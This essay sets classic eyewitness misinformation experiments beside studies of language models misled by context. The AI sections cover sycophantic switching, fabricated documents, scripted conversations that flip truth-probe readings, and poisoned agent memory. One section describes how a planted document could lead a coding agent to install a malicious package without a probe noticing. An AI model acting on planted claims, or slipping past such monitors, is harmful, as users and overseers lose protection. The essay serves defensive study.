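# Telling belief change from report bias when context misleads a language model

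## Two explanations of a misled answer

People who receive false information about an event they witnessed often repeat it later as part of what they saw. Psychologists have studied this "misinformation effect" since the 1970s, and much of the debate has been over whether the false information changes the memory or only the answer. Language models raise the same problem. A model that answers a question correctly will often answer it wrongly after a false claim appears in a user's message or a document. The model may now treat the claim as true, or it may repeat the claim while still representing it internally as false.

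In the classic experiment, reported in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed 195 students thirty colour slides of an accident, each for about three seconds. One slide showed a red Datsun at an intersection, with a stop sign for about half the students and a yield sign for the rest. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire, in which question 17 was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it stood at the stop sign or, in the other version, at the yield sign. The sign in the question matched the slide for 95 students and differed from it for the other 100. After spending twenty minutes on an unrelated story, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before from each pair. One pair showed the Datsun at a stop sign in one slide and at a yield sign in the other.

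Students chose correctly 75% of the time when their question had named the right sign. When it had named the wrong sign, they chose correctly 41% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

The gap of 34 points overstates the harm because it compares a false reminder with a true one. A better test compares the misled condition, which includes the false suggestion, with a control condition that omits it. A follow-up with 90 subjects added a control group whose question mentioned only "the intersection". In that group 19 of 30 chose correctly, compared with 13 of 30 whose question named the wrong sign and 21 of 30 whose question named the right one. The sign in the slide is called the original item, and the sign in the misleading question is called the suggested item. A sign that appeared in neither place is a new item.

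### Four explanations

Researchers agree that misleading information can lead to wrong answers. *A theoretical review of the misinformation effect* (Ayers and Reder, 1998) covers two decades of attempts to explain why, and four of the explanations are relevant here.

Loftus proposed early on that the suggestion overwrites the memory. When a student who saw a stop sign reads about a yield sign, the yield sign replaces the stop sign in memory. Under blocked access, a milder proposal, both signs remain in memory, but the newer one interferes with recall of the older, which might come back with a better cue or after more time. Under source confusion, the student can recall both signs but has forgotten that the yield sign came from a questionnaire, a failure of what psychologists call source monitoring. Under report bias, the suggestion doesn't change the memory. Some students remember the stop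 sign but pick the yield sign to oblige the experimenter. Others never noticed a sign, or forgot it, and pick the one they read about because they have no other information.

Overwriting has trouble explaining why memory for the original information can recover over time, since a destroyed record should not recover at all. Ayers and Reder describe experiments by Windschitl in which people saw a set of faces, then a set of similar faces, and later had to pick the original face from a pair that did not include the similar one. Accuracy rose slightly, from 63.2% after 45 minutes to 68.6% after 48 hours, while accuracy for faces with no similar counterpart fell from 74.8% to 69.1%.

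Reversing the order of events should also help distinguish the explanations. If people get the false account before they see the event, they have no memory of the event to overwrite, and the true item is the more recent one, so neither overwriting nor blocking by the newer item predicts an error. Ayers and Reder cite two studies in which the errors still appeared and the effect was nearly as large as usual. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus (2026), tried the reversed order in an online replication built around a car accident in the video game Grand Theft Auto and found no effect. They interpret this as favouring overwriting or blocking, but warn that the order itself may have produced the result. After almost fifty years, the choice among the memory explanations is still open.

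Report bias is easier to test for, and it accounts for part of the effect. In the follow-up with 90 subjects, Loftus and colleagues ended by explaining the purpose of the study and asking which sign each person had seen and which sign the questionnaire had mentioned. Anyone who had remembered the stop sign but chosen the yield sign out of politeness could now admit it. Only two of the 17 misled subjects who had chosen wrongly (12%) said they had done this, so politeness is unlikely to be the main cause. The result does not show how many people had forgotten the sign and relied on the questionnaire. There may have been many, since only 45% of a separate group put in the correct sign when they filled in details on a diagram of the scene right after the slides.

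Starting in 1985, other researchers examined that possibility with the modified test, which leaves the suggested item out of the choices. Wiechert and colleagues offered four answers instead of two and had participants bet points on their confidence, which reduced the misinformation effect but did not eliminate it. A meta-analysis, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, likewise attributes the effect to a mixture of memory mechanisms and answering strategies.

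Loftus and colleagues conceded in 1978 that the choice between an altered memory and two coexisting ones "cannot be resolved with the present data". Part of their reason was that nobody can prove the memory of the stop sign is gone for good, since others can always reply that the right cue hasn't been found.

*Misinformation and Memory* (Loftus and Hoffman, 1989) gives an example of a wrong answer with several possible explanations. Mike watches a robber take a hammer. Another customer, Maria, tells him it was a screwdriver, and Mike tells the police "screwdriver". He may have lost the memory of the hammer or never noticed it. He may also remember both tools but trust Maria's memory over his own, in which case his memory is undamaged and he still sincerely thinks the robber took a screwdriver.

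Whether Mike's memory was impaired is therefore a separate question from whether he believes what he says. Memory impairment means that the false information made him lose the original memory or his access to it. Belief change means that he now believes the screwdriver version of events, whatever the cause. This should also affect his other answers. For example, he would expect the police to find a screwdriver in the robber's bag. With report bias, only his answer to the original question changes. For language models, the main question is whether belief change or report bias explains the misled answer.

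### The same wrong answer from a model

A model takes in false information as text, and researchers have supplied that text in three main ways.

The simplest way to mislead a model is to have a user assert a wrong answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The models often switched to that option. When the claim is the user's own unsupported belief, researchers call the switch factual sycophancy, a term that suggests flattery, which would be report bias. But the models switched far more often when Shapira and colleagues attributed the same claim to a credible outside source. They therefore see sycophancy as one case of in-context updating, which means revising an answer in response to information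 in the context, whether or not the revision is warranted.

The misleading claim can also come from a document. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) selected advanced questions in psychology, economics and health that each of five frontier models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then put a fabricated article before each question. The models gave the article's answer in most cases, and across these questions and two older benchmarks, only about a third of responses flagged a conflict. Luo and colleagues had checked that each model knew the answer to every question beforehand, whereas Loftus and colleagues, using their diagrams, could establish only roughly that the original item had entered memory.

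The most elaborate way to mislead a model is to script an entire conversation it never had. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The model answered 77.8% of a set of yes/no questions about chakras correctly without the conversation, but none correctly after it. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%, so the script had not simply made it worse at answering.

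Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, express the comparison between conditions as a formula. If x is a question, y the model's stated answer and c the accumulated context, a belief shift is the change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where ∅ means no context. They apply the same definition to the model's actions. By this measure, 54.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted after ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety. The term "belief shift" overstates what is measured because, as Geng and colleagues recognise in a footnote, what a model states need not match what it holds internally. Like the 41% figure from 1978, a shift of this kind still needs an explanation.

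Any added text might affect a model's answer, so an empty context is not always the right control. For each question with conflicting evidence, *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) includes a control with the same question and the same number of passages but no conflict.

### Weights, activations and truth probes

With a witness, researchers have answers, confidence ratings and reaction times. With a model whose files they possess, they can look inside.

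A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights store what the model has learned about traffic signs or the capital of France, which researchers call parametric knowledge. The context is the text the model is working from at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. To produce the next word, the model converts the context into lists of numbers and uses the weights to transform them, layer after layer. These intermediate numbers are the activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likens to neural activity in a brain. In ordinary use, a different context changes the activations but not the weights.

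A truth probe is a simple classifier meant to detect from a model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built one using models from the now dated LLaMA-2 family. They ran simple true and false statements through a model, recorded the activations at the closing full stop, and averaged them separately for the true statements (μ⁺) and the false ones (μ⁻). The difference between the averages, d = μ⁺ − μ⁻, is a truth direction. For a new statement with activations x, the probe multiplies x and d entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the statement's activations resemble those of the true statements.

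Such a probe might be tracking something correlated with truth, such as how likely the wording is. Marks and Tegmark tested this in two ways. In the larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. And probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of statements where likelihood doesn't match truth.

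The statements were all simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments could not distinguish a direction for "true" from a direction for "commonly believed". The distinction hardly matters for the location of Chicago, but it matters a good deal for a planted falsehood, because a probe that tracked common belief would still mark the claim as false after the model had accepted it.

A probe may also detect real information that the model doesn't use. Causal interventions test for this by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked it to label the statement. They then replaced the model's activations, one position and one layer at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. They identified the activations that mattered to the verdict by finding which swaps pushed the label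 towards "TRUE".

In a second experiment, the researchers added the truth direction to the activations of false statements. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction taken from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, while a direction fitted to the same statements by logistic regression scored 0.33. Yet when used as probes, the two directions classified statements about equally well, so a probe's accuracy alone does not show that it has found what drives the model's answer.

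### What a conversation cannot overwrite

The comparison with human witnesses fails in one important respect, because a conversation does not change a model's weights. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) writes the model's answer without a document as P_θ(a | q) and its answer with the document as P_θ(a | q, c), where q is the question, a the answer, c the document and θ the weights, which are the same in both. Asking the question again without c therefore gives the original probabilities, and the answer can differ only because models choose words with some randomness. If a model's weights stored the fact that Hanoi is in Vietnam before a user placed it in Poland, they still store it afterwards, however much the user insists.

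When the misleading text is removed from the context, the model gives its original answer again, so the stalemate of 1978 does not arise for parametric knowledge. Researchers cannot run this test on a witness, because they cannot undo a student's exposure to the questionnaire.

This argument rules out overwriting but not the other three explanations. Access may be blocked, so that the stored fact never reaches the part of the computation that determines the answer while the false document is present. The model may register both claims but weight the document's claim more heavily than its source warrants, which resembles source confusion. Or it may represent the claim as false and repeat it anyway. All three predict a full recovery after the document is deleted, so recovery cannot distinguish them. It remains open what the activations represent while the document is still in context. A belief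 change may last only as long as the context does, but it still matters because a model always works within some context, and an agent can do a lot of damage in a single session.

To find out what a model would answer without a document, a researcher has to remove the document from the prompt, not leave it in and ask the model. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* uses a step of the second kind and describes the result as a prior reported under the prompt, which may differ from the answer the model gives with no document.

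Most experiments on models also differ from the 1978 study in where the original information comes from. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between the context and training knowledge from conflicts between two passages in the same context. The students had no lifelong knowledge of which sign stood at that corner and had seen it only once, minutes earlier. A closer equivalent would be a model that reads in one passage that the Datsun stood at a stop sign and in a later passage that it was a yield sign. The model's weights contain no information about the sign. Deleting the whole context would therefore leave the model with no answer to recover, so the researcher has to delete only the later passage.

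Even in this case, a conversation normally does not destroy the earlier information. The earlier passage is still in the context. In the usual design, each word's activations depend only on the words before it, so a later passage can change how the model uses the earlier passage's activations when it answers, but not the activations themselves.

Information can be literally overwritten when a system edits its own records. Many agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) keep written notes that persist across conversations. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested the effect of rewriting an agent's notes about its users with plausible but wrong personal details, on matters that no training data contained. The agent treated the notes as fact, and the wrong details harmed its performance more than random text did. If such a rewrite replaces the only copy, the original can't be recovered.

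Even if the weights hold the original, a false note in memory can keep misleading the agent from one conversation to the next. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026), false information in stored memory changed 82 of 1,064 multiple-choice answers although the questions stayed the same. Phi3-14b changed about a third of its cybersecurity answers, while GPT-5.4-Mini changed none. Starting a new conversation doesn't remove the note, so somebody has to find it and delete it.

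### What a monitor would miss

The difference between belief change and report bias matters to anyone who hopes to guard a model by reading its internal states. Suppose a coding agent has learned in training that a software package is malicious, and an attacker plants a document describing it as safe. The agent declares the package safe and starts to install it. Under report bias, the agent's activations still represent that claim as false, and a truth probe can detect the mismatch in time to stop the installation. If the document has changed what the model represents as true, there is no mismatch to detect. Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a scripted conversation can reverse a truth probe's readings, raise this as a problem for internal "lie detectors" in general.

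Because the model's weights don't change, an operator can also defend against a misleading document by asking a second copy of the model the same question without it and comparing the answers. This exposes the shift whether the cause is belief change or report bias. However, it also produces false alarms, because a genuine correction to outdated knowledge causes the same discrepancy as a planted lie, and an agent that rejected every correction would be of little use. If the agent learned the fact from an earlier file in the same session, the second copy helps only if the operator knows which of the two files to remove.

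## The 1985 experiments that removed the false answer from the choices

Until 1985, the dispute over the misinformation effect was mainly about whether the false information overwrote the memory or blocked access to it. As *The Fate of Memory* (Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar, 1985) pointed out, both sides assumed that the memory was "somehow affected". Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza rejected that assumption in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events* (1985). They argued that people would give the same wrong answers even if their memories were undamaged, and they devised a test on which people with undamaged memories would not make those errors.

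### Wrong answers without memory loss

Their argument rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a control group sees a repairman use a hammer in a series of slides, and 40% still remember it when they have to choose between a hammer and a screwdriver. The other 60% guess, and half of them guess correctly, so the group scores 40 + 30 = 70%.

Now suppose a second group remembers the hammer equally well but has read a narrative that mentions a screwdriver. Of the 60% who don't remember the hammer, half remember the screwdriver from the narrative. They have no reason to doubt it, so they choose it and get the question wrong. The remaining 30% guess, which adds 15 correct answers per hundred people, and the group scores 55%. Some people may also remember both tools, decide that the experimenter must know better, and choose the screwdriver. If they make up 10% of the group, the score drops to 45%. The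 misled group is then 25 points behind the control group, although the narrative hasn't made anyone forget the hammer.

The modified test replaces the screwdriver with a wrench, which appeared in neither the slides nor the narrative. People who would have chosen the screwdriver no longer can. Those who remember the hammer choose it, whatever they think of the narrative, and everyone else guesses. If a share m of the group remembers the original item, the expected score is

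m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2

which is 70% for both groups when m is 40%. A lower score in the misled group would mean that fewer of its members remember the hammer. The table adds a case in which the narrative makes a quarter of those who remembered the hammer forget it.

| Group | Remember the hammer | Score, hammer or screwdriver | Score, hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40% | 70% | 70% |
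| Misled: half of those who forgot choose the screwdriver | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Misled: another 10% remember both and defer to the narrative | 40% | 45% | 70% |
| Misled: a quarter of the memories lost, nobody defers | 30% | 47.5% | 65% |

On the original test, deference and memory loss produce almost the same score (45% and 47.5%), so a researcher could not tell from the score which had occurred. The modified test distinguishes them, as long as people who have forgotten the hammer guess rather than choose it because the wrench is unfamiliar.

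### The six experiments

McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments on this plan. *Interference in a Modified Recognition Task* (Cybenko, 2011) describes the materials. Subjects watched 79 slides in which a maintenance man enters an office, repairs a chair, steals $20 and a calculator, and leaves. The experiments tested memory for four details: the tool he used, a soft drink, a jar of coffee and a magazine. Subjects then read an account of the theft that got two of these details wrong and described the other two neutrally, for example as "a tool", so each person gave both misled and control answers. Half the subjects then took the original test and half took the modified one.

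Each detail had three interchangeable versions. The tool was a hammer, a wrench or a screwdriver, and the drink was Coke, 7-Up or Sunkist. Different groups saw different versions, so each version was the original item for some people, the suggested item for others and the new item for the rest. Because of this counterbalancing, if students tend to say Coke when they don't know the answer, the habit affects misled and control answers equally.

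Averaged across the six experiments, subjects chose correctly for 37% of the misled items and 72% of the control items on the original test. On the modified test, the figures were 72% and 75%, which reduced the gap from 35 points to three, and no experiment found a significant difference. *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) lists the individual results. On the modified test, misled items scored five to seven points lower than control items in four experiments and two to four points higher in the other two.

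McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that misleading information does not impair memory for the original. Their results also show that forgetting alone cannot explain the lower score on misled items. By the formula above, a control score of 72% on the original test implies that people remembered the item 44% of the time. If they had picked the suggestion every time they forgot, they would still have scored 44% on misled items, but they scored only 37%. So if memory was intact, people remembered the original item and chose the suggested one anyway at least 7% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since some people who forgot the hammer must have missed the screwdriver as well.

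Some may have done this out of politeness. If politeness explained the same share of wrong answers as in the 1978 debriefing (12%), it would account for between seven and eight points, just enough to fill the gap, but that 12% was only two people. Others may have been like Mike, who trusted another witness's report of a screwdriver over his own memory of a hammer, and so would have had no reason to say they were being polite.

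On the modified test, Mike would choose the hammer over the wrench and count as unimpaired. So would someone who had read about the screwdriver but never believed it. The test measures whether people still have the original information, so it cannot distinguish belief change from report bias in those who do.

### Second guesses from people who have already failed

Loftus had earlier offered another kind of evidence that the suggestion impaired memory. When people chose the suggested item, she let them guess again among the remaining options. They should have picked the original item more often than chance if it was still in memory, but they picked it no more often than chance.

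McCloskey and Zaragoza objected that this procedure selects people who never had the memory. The second guess is in effect a modified test taken only by people who have just failed the original one. In the example where misled subjects score 55%, the 45% who answer wrongly have all forgotten the hammer for ordinary reasons. If they then choose between a hammer and a wrench, they will be right half the time, even though the narrative erased no memories.

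Deference changes the prediction only slightly. If another 10% of the group remember the hammer but defer, 55% of the group answer wrongly. On the second guess, the 10% who remember will choose correctly, as will half of the other 45%, so 32.5 out of 55, or 59%, will be right. An experimenter would need a large group to tell 59% from 50%. We should therefore expect second guesses at chance with or without impairment, and McCloskey and Zaragoza were right to set them aside.

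### Could the test have missed a small loss?

The formula that makes the modified test fair also makes it less sensitive to memory loss. If the narrative causes 10% of people to forget the hammer, half of them will still choose it by guessing, so the score will drop by only five percentage points. In their reply later that year, Loftus and colleagues accepted that the original test cannot isolate memory impairment but argued that the modified test was too insensitive to detect a small impairment.

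They preferred a "betting form", on which a subject spreads 100 points over four options. Someone fairly confident of the hammer might give it 70 points and give 10 each to a wrench, a screwdriver and a crowbar. Someone with no idea would give 25 to each. More options make a lucky guess less likely, and the points separate guesses from firm memories. This is easier with many language models, because researchers can read the probability a model assigns to each option. William Benzing, a student at the University of Washington, repeated the McCloskey and Zaragoza procedure with betting forms for an honours thesis. Misled subjects did worse than controls even on the modified version.

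Benzing found a much smaller effect on the modified form than on the original one. Loftus and colleagues granted that a substantial part of the usual effect may come from people who never took in the original item and simply favour the suggestion.

Cybenko recounts two replies from McCloskey and Zaragoza. The first was that Benzing had not counterbalanced the items properly, so some options may have been more attractive for reasons unrelated to memory. The second was that a bet measures confidence as well as memory. This second worry is reasonable, because a subject who remembers the hammer well but has just read an account that contradicts it has good reason to bet less on the hammer.

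A recall test avoids both lucky guesses and bets. In 1987 Zaragoza, McCloskey and Jamis had subjects fill in a missing detail from memory, without options. Subjects recalled misled and control items equally well. By contrast, Wiechert and colleagues still found an effect, though a reduced one, using four options and bets. Neither result rules out a loss of a few points.

### Blended memories

Loftus and colleagues also argued that the modified test might offer the wrong choices. Suppose the narrative leaves the subject with a memory that has features of both a hammer and a screwdriver. A subject choosing between a hammer and a wrench can't report that memory, and may pick the hammer because it is the closer match. The test would then count an altered memory as intact.

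Loftus and colleagues' main example was a 1983 study by Weinberg, Wadsworth and Baron. Subjects saw a car at a yellow yield sign, and some then read that it was a stop sign. On a modified test, all subjects chose between a yellow yield sign and a red one. Misled subjects did worse than controls, unlike in the 1985 experiments. Loftus and colleagues considered the red yield sign the ideal option because it combined the shape of the original sign with the colour of a stop sign.

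McCloskey and Zaragoza thought the red yield sign was an unfortunate option for the same reason. A subject who has forgotten the original yield sign but remembers reading about a stop sign would pick the red yield sign because stop signs are red. The modified test works only if the new item is no more similar to the suggested item than the original is, and here it was much more similar. Counterbalancing would have helped: if half the subjects had first seen a red yield sign, the same habit would have raised their scores, and the bias would have cancelled out. Without counterbalancing, a blended memory and a biased guess would produce the same result, so the results cannot show which occurred.

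Colours provide better evidence, because people can report a shade between two others. In an experiment Loftus published in 1977, subjects saw a green car drive past an accident, and some later read that the car was blue. The subjects then picked the car's colour from a wheel of 30 strips. Some of those who had read "blue" chose a solid blue, and others chose a bluish green instead of the true green.

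A subject who remembers both colours might deliberately compromise by choosing a colour between them. Loftus and colleagues doubted this because subjects held to their answers with such conviction. They compared the effect to Anne Treisman's experiments, in which people shown a red T and a green P sometimes insist that they saw a green T. But McCloskey and Zaragoza were asking what subjects had stored in memory, and conviction is evidence about what they believe. They replied that a blended answer doesn't require a blended memory, and that nobody had explained how the blending works, such as why a yellow yield sign and a stop sign should combine into a red yield sign rather than a yellow stop sign.

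Loftus and colleagues conceded that it might be impossible to tell whether the parts of a blend are stored together or combined only when a person answers. They suggested studying what people honestly claim to remember, which they considered more relevant than "some elusive trace" that neither the subject nor the researcher can reach.

### Wagenaar and Boer's attempt to separate the explanations

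Willem Wagenaar, who co-wrote that reply, still looked for the trace. Wagenaar and Boer (1987), in *Misleading postevent information*, turned three explanations into mathematical models and ran an experiment to choose between them. In the destructive updating model, the false information overwrites the original memory, while in the coexistence model it blocks access to that memory. The no-conflict model follows McCloskey and Zaragoza's position but leaves out deference, so the false information affects only people who have no memory of the original.

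A co-written chapter in Matzke's *Bayesian explorations in mathematical psychology* (2014) describes the procedure. The 562 participants saw a picture story about a car hitting a pedestrian. In one picture the car stood at a traffic light that was red, yellow or green. A later question mentioned the "traffic light", a "stop sign" or only the "intersection", depending on the group. Participants then chose between a picture with a traffic light and one with a stop sign. Finally, the experimenters told everyone that the traffic light was correct and asked what colour it had been.

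The colour question tests whether a memory that seemed lost can still be recalled. Suppose a participant noticed a green light, later read about a stop sign and then chose the stop sign picture. If reading about the stop sign destroyed the memory of the light, the participant can only guess its colour, with a one in three chance of being right. If it only suppressed the memory, the participant should be able to recall that the light was green.

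Each model is a tree of probabilities. In the no-conflict model, p is the probability that a person stores the traffic light, c the probability that someone who stores the light also stores its colour, and q the probability of storing the stop sign. A misled person can get both questions wrong in two ways, and in both the traffic light was never stored. Either the person stored the stop sign, chose it and then guessed the wrong colour, or the person stored neither sign and guessed wrongly twice:

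P(both wrong) = (1 − p) × q × 2/3 + (1 − p) × (1 − q) × 1/2 × 2/3

The best-fitting values of p and q were both 0.50, which makes this 25%. With these values, the model predicts that 62.5% of misled participants choose the traffic light, compared with 75% of those whose question mentioned only the intersection. The calculation is the same as McCloskey and Zaragoza's, with half the group remembering the original.

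The other two models each add one probability. One adds d, the probability that the stop sign destroys the memory of the light, and the other adds s, the probability that the sign suppresses that memory. Wagenaar and Boer's best estimate of d was zero, which makes the destructive updating model identical to the no-conflict model. Their estimate of s was 0.20. They reported that the no-conflict model fitted almost perfectly and that telling the three models apart "appeared to be impossible in actual practice", so they accepted the no-conflict model because it was the simplest.

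Matzke and colleagues reanalysed the data with methods that weigh how well a model fits against how flexible it is. If all three models are equally likely beforehand, then given the data, the coexistence model has a probability of 51%, the no-conflict model 36% and destructive updating 13%. A cruder method, which penalises each extra parameter more heavily, gives the no-conflict model a weight of 86%. Destructive updating comes last by every method, but mainly because it has a parameter that the data don't require. The estimate of zero for d was very uncertain, and Matzke and colleagues conclude that the data are somewhat ambiguous and do not support destructive updating.

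The experiment had 562 participants but settled little, because few of them could help distinguish destruction from suppression. To do so, a participant must have stored the traffic light, its colour and the stop sign. By the no-conflict estimates, about 14% (0.50 × 0.57 × 0.50) of the group that read about a stop sign had stored all three. If the three groups were equal in size, that is around 27 people, and some of them would have guessed the right colour anyway.

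### Pooling the modified tests

Combining experiments makes a small loss of memory easier to detect. Payne and colleagues collected 48 comparisons that used the modified test, from 13 articles and book chapters, and dropped four in which nearly everyone answered correctly. Only 14 of the remaining 44 had shown a significant effect on their own. Across all 44, people averaged 75.8% correct on control items and 71.7% on misled items, a gap too consistent to be chance. Accuracy was lower for misled items in 30 of the 40 comparisons that were not ties.

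People who have lost the memory still guess correctly half the time, so a gap of 4.1 points corresponds to memory loss in about 8% of cases, and the variation between comparisons allows a range of about 5% to 12%. McCloskey and Zaragoza were therefore wrong that memory is not impaired, but right that impairment cannot explain most of the effect. Even if everyone who lost the original item chose the suggestion, that would account for only eight of the 35 points by which misled items trailed on their original test.

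Payne and colleagues also explain why single experiments so often found no effect. Misleading information can only remove memories that people have, so the effect is small when few people remember the item. Suppose it removes one in six of the memories that would otherwise survive. When controls score 60%, only 20% of them remember the item, and the expected gap between controls and misled subjects is less than two points. When controls score 80%, 60% remember it and the expected gap is five points. The published results fit this pattern, with controls averaging 81.1% in the comparisons that found a significant effect and 73.6% in the others.

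Luck could create a similar pattern, because the gap between the control group and the misled group also widens when the control group happens to do well. But luck should produce large gaps in the opposite direction just as often, and there are very few. Payne and colleagues thought it unlikely that researchers had left about 14 significant reversals unpublished. Their argument is fairly convincing, because journals in this field regularly published null results.

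The gap varies widely between experiments, though. In the data Payne and colleagues list, it averages 7.4 points when at least a day passed between the event and the test, and 2.6 points when everything took place in one session. A longer delay may leave memories more vulnerable, but the experiments with long delays also had higher control scores, partly because researchers made the material easier to remember. For example, in one set of experiments, Belli and colleagues showed each slide for five seconds before a long delay and for 0.3 seconds before a short one. The five largest gaps, of 12 to 18 points, all come from two studies of children. The other 39 comparisons average 2.6 points, close to the three points McCloskey and Zaragoza found with their own subjects.

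### Interference without a false claim

Half of the 14 significant results come from Carla Chandler's experiments, which contained no misinformation. Chandler suspected that a hammer has so many distinctive features that some would survive even in a damaged memory and be enough to tell it from a wrench. She therefore used photographs of lakes, forests and flowers, each cut vertically into three similar strips. Subjects studied one strip from each photograph and later saw a second strip from half of the photographs. On the test, they chose between the strip they had studied and the third strip, which was new.

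According to Cybenko's summary, subjects recognised about 80% of the strips when no similar strip followed, and about 73% when one did. Cybenko repeated the experiment with 32 students and found 75.8% and 68.7%. Nobody had told these subjects anything false, so neither politeness towards the experimenter nor trust in a narrative can explain the errors. Similar material can interfere with a memory without changing what a person wants to report.

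The interference disappeared when subjects saw each picture for only four seconds and when they had to learn 140 pictures. Both changes lowered the control scores to between 65% and 68%. The interference also disappeared when Chandler delayed the test by 48 hours. Subjects then recognised 81% of the strips that a similar one had followed and 80% of the others. This recovery counts against overwriting, as does the similar one Windschitl found with faces.

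Another of Chandler's findings supported overwriting. A similar strip impaired memory of the original when shown after it, but made almost no difference when shown before it. If the two memories simply competed, the order should matter less. But when Cybenko replaced the photographs with words, or showed the interfering pictures several times, earlier material interfered too. Overwriting cannot explain these errors, or those in the studies that gave people the false account before the event.

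## Asking about each item separately, and about where it came from

On the modified test, a student who saw a Coke can in the slides and then read about a 7-Up can has to choose between Coke and Sunkist. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, pointed out that the student can answer correctly either by remembering the Coke or by being sure that there was no Sunkist. If people are good at knowing what they haven't seen, a misled group could match a control group even though fewer of its members remember the original item.

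Students still need some memory of the scene to rule out Sunkist. McCloskey and Zaragoza rotated the brands, so a student with no memory of the original can had no more reason to reject Sunkist than Coke. But a faint memory is enough, so a student who recalls only that the can wasn't orange will pick Coke, as will one to whom Sunkist feels slightly less familiar. Both pass the modified test, though they might not be willing to say "I saw a Coke".

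### A yes or no for each item

Tversky and Tuchin therefore asked about each item separately. They showed 72 Stanford students the slides of the office theft, followed by a narrative that misled each student about either the soft drink or the magazine and described the other neutrally. They left out the tool, partly because the story implied that the man used only one. The students then marked 32 statements as true or false based on the slides, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The six key statements covered three soft drinks and three magazines, with one statement for each.

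| Group and item | Correct answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, original | 65% | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Control, new | 76% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Misled, original | 43% | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Misled, suggested | 38% | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Misled, new | 76% | 3.1 | 2.4 |

Misled students recognised the original item 22 percentage points less often than controls did, but rejected new items equally well. They accepted the suggested item 62% of the time, more often than the item they had seen. Tversky and Tuchin thought the high rejection rate for new items explained why the 1985 experiments found no difference between the groups.

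People are usually more confident when they are right, but misled students were more confident when they were wrong about the original or suggested item, though the difference was statistically reliable only for the suggested item. Those who wrongly said they had seen the 7-Up were almost as sure (3.6) as controls who correctly recognised the Coke (3.8). Most of these errors were therefore probably not guesses. They could still have come from trust in the narrative, since a student who thought it was accurate would also have reason to feel sure.

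### Could there have been only one can?

McCloskey and Zaragoza sent Tversky and Tuchin a reply in 1987. Suppose a student forgot the Coke for ordinary reasons but remembers the 7-Up from the narrative. If the student assumes there was only one can on the desk, they will answer no to "Was there a Coke?" The narrative has then produced a wrong answer about the original without damaging any memory.

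Tversky and Tuchin answered that the office was cluttered enough to hold several cans, and that few people would reason so elaborately in the middle of a long true/false test. They also argued that the same assumption would lead students who remembered only the Coke to reject the 7-Up. This last argument is weak because the narrative was more recent and drew attention to the can, so more students probably remembered only the 7-Up than only the Coke.

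Their most direct evidence was that 19% of misled students accepted both the original and the suggested item, about twice the share of controls who accepted both the original and a new item. These students clearly did not treat the two items as alternatives, but others may have. Misled students who accepted the original were less likely to accept the suggestion than those who rejected the original (44% versus 75%), as they would be if some of them treated the two as alternatives.

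The new items provide a better check. A student who rejects Coke because they believe the can was 7-Up should reject Sunkist for the same reason. Misled students should therefore reject new items more often than controls do, but in Tversky and Tuchin's data they did not.

Robert Belli ran a similar yes/no study, also published in 1989, in which this did happen. The main difference, as Loftus and Hoffman explain, was that Belli asked each person only one question about each object, such as whether there was a hammer or whether there was a wrench. Misled subjects again said yes to the original item less often than controls, but they were also better at rejecting the new item. Contrary to what Tversky and Tuchin believed, asking a single question doesn't avoid the "only one can" problem, because a subject who remembers reading about a screwdriver can rule out a hammer without being asked about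 the screwdriver.

Belli dealt with the problem differently, by comparing how often people said "no" to the original item and to a new one. If the suggestion affects only people who have forgotten the original, it should increase "no" answers to both items equally. A larger increase for the original needs another explanation. Belli concluded that people accepted the suggestion when they had no memory of the original, and that the suggestion also interfered with existing memories.

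### Separating knowledge from willingness to say yes

Some people say yes more readily than others, which skews a yes/no test but not a forced choice. Signal detection theory separates this tendency from what people know.

The theory assumes that every item on a test produces evidence of some strength, such as a feeling of familiarity. Seen items tend to produce stronger evidence than unseen ones, but the two ranges overlap. The person says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, which psychologists call the response criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the average strength for seen items and the average for unseen ones. Moving the criterion changes how often the person says yes to both seen and unseen items without changing sensitivity.

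To estimate both, a researcher needs the hit rate H, which is the share of seen items that people accept, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of unseen items that they accept. If z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve, then

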